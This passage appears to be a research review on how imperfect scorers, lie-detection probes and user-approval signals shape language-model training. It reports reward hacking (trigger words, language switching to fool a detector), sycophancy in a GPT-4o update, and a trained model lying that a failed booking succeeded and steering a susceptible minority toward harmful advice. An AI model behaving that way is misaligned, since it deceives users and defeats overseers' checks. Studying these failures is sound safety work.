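The denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench show how a probe can respond to something other than deception. On Llama 3.3, the benchmark's own probe had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies were statements such as "I do not know the answer." A rule that flagged every such statement would reach an AUC of 0.92 without using any activations, so a high score on this test may reflect only the wording of the answers.

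To remove that clue, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence. Detectors built by contrasting the activations of honest and deceptive role-play characters then did no better on Llama than directions chosen at random. Another detector, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the highest detection rate for any of their six detectors on any model was 47%.

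Some of these failures may be due to errors in the test. The hazardous questions come from a public dataset, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of its answers may be mislabelled. In a related part of Liars' Bench, their automated check disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies. A detector that correctly classified such a reply as truthful would have been marked wrong.

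### Agreement among the model's own answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked the same question again. A scorer can therefore generate more answers to the question and measure how well they match. This method needs no web search or labelled examples, but each extra answer takes as much computation to generate as the original, and the score can't be calculated until all of them are finished.

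In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers against its own most common answer. The model writes 64 answers to each problem. The training program keeps 32 of them and gives each a score of 1 if it matches the most common of the 64 and 0 if it doesn't. A 7-billion-parameter maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the same problems it was tested on, but the training didn't use the official answers.

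The method improved results on AIME even though the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten attempts produce 7 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong answers, all different. The vote wrongly selects 7, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly get 0, so seven of the ten scores are right. For this reason, 92% of the initial scores on AIME were right.

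The 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, the three wrong scores reward both 7s and give no reward to 12, the only correct answer. With the average score of 0.2 as the baseline, the update makes 7 more likely and 12 less likely. The improvement on AIME therefore probably came mostly from problems where the vote was right, along with whatever the model learned from them that helped on the other problems.

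When a question has only two plausible answers, a wrong majority vote makes every score wrong. If the correct answer is "Saturn" but the model answers "Jupiter" 70% of the time, "Jupiter" will win almost every vote among 64 answers. Every "Jupiter" then scores 1 and every "Saturn" scores 0. Training on these scores raises the share of "Jupiter", which makes the next vote more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Later methods reword the question or have the model compare its own solutions before choosing a label, but *TRUER* (2026) points out that these corrections still come from the model itself.

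Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. They compared models' answers to trivia and science questions with reference answers, then sampled each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples repeated it. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the questions. On self-consistent errors its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so this weakness won't disappear as models grow.

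Probes trained to spot factual errors also did poorly, though not as badly. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other, their AUC was 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.92 on varying ones. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations as it processed the same answer raised the AUC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

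A repeated mistake can do more harm than a random one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of an exam question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the researchers reordered the options. Another chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. A scorer that checks only whether a model's answers agree would flag the first version and pass the second. The paper concludes that existing hallucination detectors mostly measure consistency, and that finding persistent errors may require checking answers against outside knowledge.

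### Evidence that arrives later

Some answers can be tested. If a coding assistant writes a program that comes with forty tests, a server can run all forty and use the share that pass as the score, usually within minutes and at little cost. The score measures only whether the program passes those tests. If the assistant ran just the first two and reported that "every test I ran passed", the score would reveal that the program fails the other thirty-eight, but not whether the assistant meant to mislead.

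Liao and colleagues added a test of this kind to majority voting. A separate language model turns the steps of each maths solution into a short Python program and runs it. Answers that match the program's output get extra votes. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained this way solved 20.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 15.8% after training on a plain majority vote. Across three maths tests, the average score rose from 45.9% to 48.8%. The check isn't completely independent because the program follows the solution's own steps, so a solution that misreads the problem but calculates correctly could still pass.

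For most conversations, the only later evidence is what the user says next. Scoring that message with a judge model, as OpenClaw-RL does, can take as little as one extra model call and no search, but the user may reply a minute later, a month later or never.

A user's correction can contain facts that the other scorers have no access to. For example, a user may know that a café the chatbot recommended closed last week, before the news is on any website. But the score measures only whether the user objected, so it misses mistakes the user never discovers.

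### Flags when lies are rare

Even an accurate lie detector produces many false alarms if most answers are honest. Suppose a service scores 10,000 answers, of which 1% are deceptive. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 deceptive answers. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

Those rates are better than most measured ones. The Apollo probe's original developers reported a detection rate of 96% at a 1% false alarm rate on one set of role-played lies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The table applies this result and the best one from Al Zami and colleagues to the same 10,000 responses.

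| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the example) | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 73.2% (Apollo, corrected) | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 47% (best result on Liars' Bench) | 47 | 99 | 32% |

The result depends heavily on how common lies are. If 10% of the responses were deceptive, the 95% detector would flag 950 lies and 90 honest answers. If 0.1% were deceptive, it would flag about 10 lies and 100 honest answers. The operator of a live service doesn't know how common lies are, and can't be sure of the 1% false alarm rate either, because developers usually set it on a fixed collection of ordinary instructions that may not resemble what users ask.

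A developer could run a slower, more expensive check on only the 194 flagged responses, which would cost far less than checking all 10,000. If the flags go straight into training, their effect depends on which honest answers are wrongly flagged. If the 99 false alarms were spread evenly, they would penalize 1% of honest answers of every kind. But one of the detectors that Al Zami and colleagues built flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not it was true. Training on those flags would teach a model to stop admitting ignorance.

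## What random and systematic scoring errors do to learning

A scorer's mistakes affect a model only through the updates they cause. In the two-answer example, a perfect scorer made every update favour "Saturn". Suppose the model still answers "Saturn" 60% of the time, but the scorer now flags 70% of false answers and 10% of truthful ones, giving −1 to each answer it flags and +1 to each it passes.

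### The error multiplier

There are now four possible outcomes.

| Answer given | Verdict | Probability | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | Passed (+1) | 0.54 | +0.4η |
| Saturn | Flagged (−1) | 0.06 | −0.4η |
| Jupiter | Flagged (−1) | 0.28 | +0.6η |
| Jupiter | Passed (+1) | 0.12 | −0.6η |

The two outcomes in which the scorer is wrong push the model towards "Jupiter" and make up 18% of single-response updates. Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected change of 0.288η. With the perfect scorer it was 0.48η, so the errors reduce the expected change by 40%.

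The same calculation works for any detection rate d and false alarm rate f. A truthful answer's average score is 1 − 2f and a false answer's is 1 − 2d, so:

expected change in z = ηp(1 − p)[(1 − 2f) − (1 − 2d)] = 2ηp(1 − p)(d − f)

This is the perfect scorer's update multiplied by d − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same multiplier for GRPO. In the paper's equations, the model learns if the multiplier is positive, drifts if it is zero and unlearns correct answers if it is negative. A multiplier of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed but doesn't change where the model ends up.

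A scorer can be accurate and still have a multiplier of zero. If 95% of answers are truthful, a scorer that never flags anything is right 95% of the time and teaches the model nothing. Conversely, if only 1% of answers were deceptive, most flags from the best lie detector on Liars' Bench would be wrong, but its multiplier would still be 0.47 − 0.01 = 0.46. The expected update would favour honesty, provided the detector was equally likely to flag every kind of honest answer by mistake.

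### Errors that average out

Scoring errors are independent if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is truthful, and not on its subject, its wording or the scorer's other mistakes. Averaging many updates then reduces the effect of these errors, as it did for the noise in single responses. With this scorer, one response pushes the model the wrong way 18% of the time, but a batch of 16 answers to the same question does so only about 0.4% of the time. The average update is still only 0.6 times as large as with a perfect scorer, but the developer can make up for this with about two-thirds more updates.

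OpenClaw-RL can apply the same principle by asking a judge model several times and taking the majority verdict. Three independent verdicts would raise the detection rate from 70% to 78% and lower the false alarm rate from 10% to about 3%, giving a multiplier of 0.76. If the judge makes the same mistake all three times, voting doesn't help. Using different judges may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, cites a panel of nine leading models whose mistakes overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

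### Errors that repeat

Systematic errors depend on something about the question or the answer. Suppose a scorer's multiplier is 0.8 on 95% of topics and −0.4 on the other 5%. A fact-checker with an old database could have a multiplier of −0.4 on recently changed facts if it flagged 60% of truthful answers about them and 20% of false ones. Polite users who thank a chatbot for a wrong answer could have a similar effect.

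This scorer's average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.4) = 0.74, which is better than the 0.6 of the scorer in the moon example. But on the 5% of topics where the multiplier is negative, the expected update favours the false answer. Averaging more responses brings each update closer to its expected value, so on those topics a larger batch makes the model learn the falsehood more reliably.

If the model starts by answering every question truthfully 60% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1, about 190 average updates per question raise that rate to 96% on most topics and lower it to 10% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 92%, so the training would look successful on a test that reports only overall accuracy. This calculation treats each topic separately, but in a real model the topics share weights, so training on one could help or harm another.

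A KL penalty limits the damage. If the training program subtracts the KL divergence from the reference model, weighted by 1, from the score, the log-odds of the truthful answer settle at their starting value plus twice the multiplier. A multiplier of −0.4 then takes the model from 60% to 40% truthful and no lower. The penalty also makes random errors more harmful, because they weaken the incentive to answer truthfully without weakening the penalty. Starting from 60%, the model would settle at 92% truthful with a perfect scorer but at 83% with a multiplier of 0.6, however long training continued.

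### When guessing pays

When the model can decline to answer, the multiplier alone doesn't determine whether guessing scores better than declining. Suppose "I don't know" always scores 0, and let p now be the chance that the model's guess is right. With a perfect scorer, the average score for guessing is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is above 0 only if p is above 0.5. With the scorer in the moon example, the average is 0.8p − 0.4(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.4, which is above 0 whenever p is above one-third. For any scorer with a positive multiplier, guessing scores better on average when p is above (d − 0.5)/(d − f).

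| Scorer | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Multiplier | Guessing pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| Moon example | 70% | 10% | 0.6 | 33% |
| Very lenient | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Harsh | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 82% |

The harsh scorer's multiplier is close to that of the scorer in the moon example, but it has the opposite effect on guessing. Under the harsh scorer, a model that is 80% likely to be right scores better on average by saying "I don't know", even though four out of five of those refusals withhold a correct answer. The very lenient scorer misses more than half of false answers, so even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores above 0 on average.

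These thresholds matter most for questions that rarely come up in training. If the same question came up hundreds of times, the updates would make the model more likely to give the correct answer. When a question appears only once, its score can't supply a fact the model lacks, but it can change how readily the model guesses on other questions.

A developer who wants the model to guess only when it is more likely right than wrong could change the score for "I don't know" to 0.2 with the scorer in the moon example, or to −0.35 with the harsh one. But the developer would need to know both error rates to choose the value. A value that suits history questions could also make the model needlessly answer "I don't know" to medical questions if the scorer is harsher on those.

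### How much noise models tolerate

Most experiments on scoring errors train models on maths or code, where researchers can start with a reliable scorer and add errors deliberately. These experiments are laboratory runs rather than updates to live products, and their results disagree.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, using the share of tests passed as the score. For randomly chosen problems, they reversed every test result for the whole group of programs the model had written. With 20% of groups reversed (a multiplier of 0.6), the trained model's average score on new problems was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger at 40% and above. The test had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20%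 includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

The effect also depended on whether errors hit individual programs or whole groups of them. Reversing the results for 10% of individual programs lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing them for 10% of groups lowered it to 89.1%. Group errors may do less harm because they reverse the model's comparison of its own programs but keep it consistent. Neither case exactly matches a live service, which has only one response per prompt.

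Gupta and Joshi report even greater tolerance of scoring errors. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with scores reversed on 40% of maths questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct scores. Reversing 40% gives a multiplier of only 0.2. But a Llama model of similar size from Meta collapsed when 30% of scores were reversed, although a multiplier of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

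Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that models tolerate noise well. From an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong maths answers written by a model, they removed the 16.4% that were or might have been correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the remaining wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was, and they found no safe level in between.

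The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's answer key were mistakes the model was already inclined to make. When the key contained only wrong answers, the model's average score during training was 149% higher than with correct ones, because it could score well by repeating its own errors. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

They also tested the effect of human errors. In a sample of 600 training examples for writing database queries, they found and corrected mistakes in 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

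Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of scoring error. If random errors reverse fewer than half of the scores, the scorer still penalizes a model's most common mistake more often than it rewards it, but a wrong answer key rewards that mistake every time. This fits the arithmetic, because a wrong key can make the multiplier negative for one question even when the average over all questions is positive.

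Systematic errors do not always do much harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. In most settings, results stayed close to those of clean training when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers on maths and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems. The model's existing ability may partly explain these results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models tolerate noise better on tasks they already handle well, although correct scores gave the best results throughout.

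Scores assigned at random have a multiplier of zero, so they should produce no improvement, but Gupta and Joshi report that random scores raised a Qwen maths model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct scores. Llama models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so some of the apparent tolerance for noise may come from testing models on problems that were in their training data.

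In practice, simple rules for comparing answers tend to reject correct ones, while judge models tend to accept wrong ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct maths answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a multiplier of 0.90. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a multiplier of 0.50.

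A developer who knows the scorer's error rates can rescale the updates to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes having a small language model review some of the answers that a rule rejects, to estimate how many were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points with real scorers. But Zhu and Kang found that it failed on answer keys containing the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. A correction based on an average error rate can't compensate for a scorer that is right on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

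### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Some scoring errors depend on a feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding specific faults to a perfect scorer for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Both models started at around 20% correct and reached about 90% with the perfect scorer.

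Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the models' final accuracy. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a common mathematical format had a similar effect, since the models learned to use another format. Even a scorer that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

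Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. One faulty scorer passed wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every answer, so its scores gave the models little training signal, and their accuracy levelled off.

Another scorer passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model put it at the start of otherwise normal working, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect scorer. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and invented the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

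Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Common phrases that usually appeared in wrong answers led to collapse, while those that usually appeared in correct answers made accuracy level off. Rare phrases from wrong answers tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them. A scorer's average error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one comparison, a scorer that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. It still did more damage, because it trained the model to give answers that were too high or too low.

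These models produced the words that triggered the fault by chance, and training reinforced those words. A user who discovered such a fault could also exploit it deliberately.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a flawed scorer can improve a model at first and then make it worse even as its score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) gives formulas for this effect in models trained against a scorer that had learned to imitate human preferences.

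Early in training, the answers that score well are mostly better answers. Once the model gives better answers nearly every time, the remaining differences in score come increasingly from the scorer's mistakes, so training favours answers that benefit from those mistakes. Topics with a multiplier of −0.4 have no such early phase. On these topics, the average score rises from 0.12 to 0.52 as truthfulness falls from 60% to 10%.

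Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The trained model's performance on the real tests peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, but the judge's scores kept rising, so the decline was not visible in them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, performance peaked at 87.1% and ended at 86.9%. The researchers ran each judge only once, so the size of the difference between the two is uncertain.

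A scorer's multiplier can also shrink as the model improves, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. If the judge's false alarm rate stayed at 10%, its multiplier would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. In a training run based on majority votes, the share of correct scores fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, even as the average score rose. A developer who measured either scorer only before training would have overestimated how accurate it was later.

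### Refreshing the scorer

One response is to keep correcting the scorer as the model changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a cheap scorer for routine training and a stronger, more expensive judge to update it. In separate tests, they trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. Each model's scorer started as a copy of that model, and larger Claude models served as the judges.

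Training against the original scorer raised the expert's ratings at first, but overoptimisation set in within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton then tried updating the scorer in two ways, by rewriting its grading instructions using the expert's comments and by retraining it on the expert's written assessments of the model's latest work. The table shows each method's improvement as a share of what the models gained when the expert scored every response.

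| Scorer | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Giving the scorer new instructions helped with the stories mainly the first time, and for the research plans it worked no better than keeping the original scorer. Retraining the scorer worked much better, but only when it learned from the expert's written reasons. A scorer trained on numerical scores alone matched the expert well after each retraining, but became overoptimised again within 200 steps.

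Both tests used the expert's own ratings to define success, so the results would not reveal a blind spot that the cheap scorer picked up from the expert. The tests covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and neither task measured truthfulness.

Egashira and colleagues avoided relying on a fallible expert by returning to their perfect arithmetic scorer at regular intervals. When they used it every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. Even then, the model usually kept the triggering habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

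Timing matters because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. When they used new instructions, they had the expert assess about 100 responses every 50 training steps, and refreshed the scorer if the ratings had dropped significantly. That averages two expert assessments per update, which is probably feasible for a service that updates in large batches.

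## When the score follows users' approval

The expert in Ye and Benton's experiments was expensive to consult, but a chatbot's users react to its answers for free. They click thumbs up or down, write "thanks", keep talking or leave without complaining, and software can turn any of these reactions into a score. The score measures whether the user was satisfied, and a false answer that looks true can also satisfy a user.

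### From reactions to scores

The simplest rule gives +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, but most users click neither. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Because users leave one on about 0.1% of messages, they trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, and used that probability as the score.

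A predictor can also score answers that no user sees. A live user sees only one reply to each message, but the training program can generate four, have the predictor score them all and train on the best.

Nie, Guan and colleagues built similar predictors for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). One predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up, and another whether they will write again within ten minutes. When users write thanks or complaints in ordinary text, a judge model has to interpret them, as in OpenClaw-RL.

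Systems differ in how they score a reply that gets no explicit feedback. In the data for Meta's heart predictor, a reply without a heart is labeled 0, meaning bad. OpenClaw-RL's judge gives +1 when the user moves on to the next step without complaining.

Each reaction can have causes other than the answer being true. A user may send a heart because the tone was warm, or say "thanks" to be polite. A user may write again because the conversation is interesting or because the first answer failed. A user who doesn't complain may not have noticed the mistake.

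### A wrong bus time

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves on Sunday, and the chatbot has no timetable. It can invent a time, such as 22:40, or decline to give one and suggest the bus company's website. Of every 100 people who get the invented time, 60 say thanks and 40 leave silently. Of every 100 who get the honest reply, 20 say thanks, 40 complain and 40 leave silently.

If thanks score +1, complaints −1 and silence 0, the invented time averages 0.6 and the honest reply −0.2. When the model is equally likely to give either, the expected change in the log-odds of the honest reply is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2 − 0.6)η = −0.2η, so training makes the model more likely to invent a time. Some of the 60 users who gave thanks will miss their bus, but only after the service has recorded their thanks.

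These numbers are made up, but Han and colleagues saw a related effect. Their predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please users at the expense of candour.

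The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary score rates a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs score rates the flattering reply 0.5 higher. Training on the primary score alone would favour the candid reply. If the thumbs score gets 30% of the weight, the candid reply's advantage becomes 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually gave the scores.

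The update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, including those for behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update.

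The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the model was better. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measure much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a more flattering model could have passed without being better.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

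OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help in the bus example, since a stranded user is eventually dissatisfied, but not when the user never discovers the mistake.

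In this episode, OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and released it to everyone, rather than updating the model after each response. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can be a misleading signal in both the training and the testing of a live product. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs score contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs score and kept the other changes.

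### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of approval. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart predictor, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. If users of the original version left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, the 28% rise means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The replies became noticeably more positive and "bubbly". In tests before release, the model's helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and its safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. With too much weight on hearts, the model repeatedly ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

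The goodbyes earned higher scores because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up ratings also tend to come at the end of a chat, amid thanks and flattery. They also found that users often leave a clarifying question unrated and then reward the final answer, so the predictor gave long answers higher scores than useful questions. The predictors could also base a score on signs of a romantic role-play or an already happy user, without judging the latest reply.

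For these reasons, Nie and colleagues did not use the predictors as direct scores in reinforcement learning. They used them only to help select good replies for the model to imitate, and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. Although their product was built for entertainment and companionship, and they measured success by how much people used it, they still considered users' reactions too easy to exploit.

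### Feedback in real chat logs

Reactions written in ordinary text are more common than clicks, but software has to find them first. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The LMSYS conversations came from a site where people compare chatbots.

The researchers first labelled about 100 conversations by hand. They marked each user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it or asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, but little of it was praise.

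They then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the labelling. When it sorted every message in a conversation into positive, negative or no feedback, it agreed with the human labels 55% of the time. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. A training program that used these labels would therefore miss or misread many reactions, whether or not the users were right.

The training experiments compared several ways of using the feedback. One used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response. The others trained a smaller model to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with or without access to the user's criticism. The table gives the results of training Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, on WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers to the short questions in MT-Bench and the longer, more detailed requests in WildBench.

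| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to messages whose first answer drew criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that took the criticism into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the criticism gave the best result on short questions and the worst on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users' corrections often contain something the original request left out. Learning to guess these unstated wishes may help the model with a vague question but distract it from a request that is already detailed. A second model, Mistral, improved on both tests under every method with WildChat data. On WildBench, however, it too did much better with new answers to random messages (56.2) than with answers that used the criticism (31.8).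 Much of the benefit evidently came from imitating a stronger model rather than from users' feedback.

Praise was a particularly unreliable sign of a good answer. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules ("jailbreak" it) and praised harmful output to encourage more of it. Rewarding every praised answer would reinforce that output. The problem is probably more common in LMSYS than in ordinary use, because people visit the site to test chatbots. Users can also give misleading feedback to try to change a future model.

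Fewer than 3% of the sampled responses in the logs were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users had praised the answer, criticized it or done neither. This doesn't support the idea that users mostly punish refusals. Meta's heart predictor did score valid refusals lower, however, so any bias against refusals may depend on which reaction a service collects.

### Training on simulated approval

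An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when training optimizes much harder for users' approval. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, the researchers trained it with KTO on the conversations rated especially high or low, and the new version went into the next round.

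In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, whereas in the bus example it only guessed.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned a subtler way to avoid the bad news. It talked users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

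In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could learn a different response for each group because each conversation began with a description of the user. The model learned this behavior even when the descriptions didn't call the users who rewarded encouragement gullible.

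The change barely showed in scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

These results depend on users that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, and language models played all of them. The experiments show that training on approval can produce deception aimed at a small group, but they can't show how often real users would reward that deception.

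### How much do people prefer agreement?

Later evidence from real people is less alarming. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at three datasets in which people chose between responses. A judge model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

People preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from paid workers; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. The preference was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

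The exceptions matter for live products because Chatbot Arena's visitors are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users rating their own conversations. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena showed a 23.4-point preference for agreement, while Community Alignment showed a 2.3-point preference against it. Chatbot Arena's preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 points on high-stakes claims.

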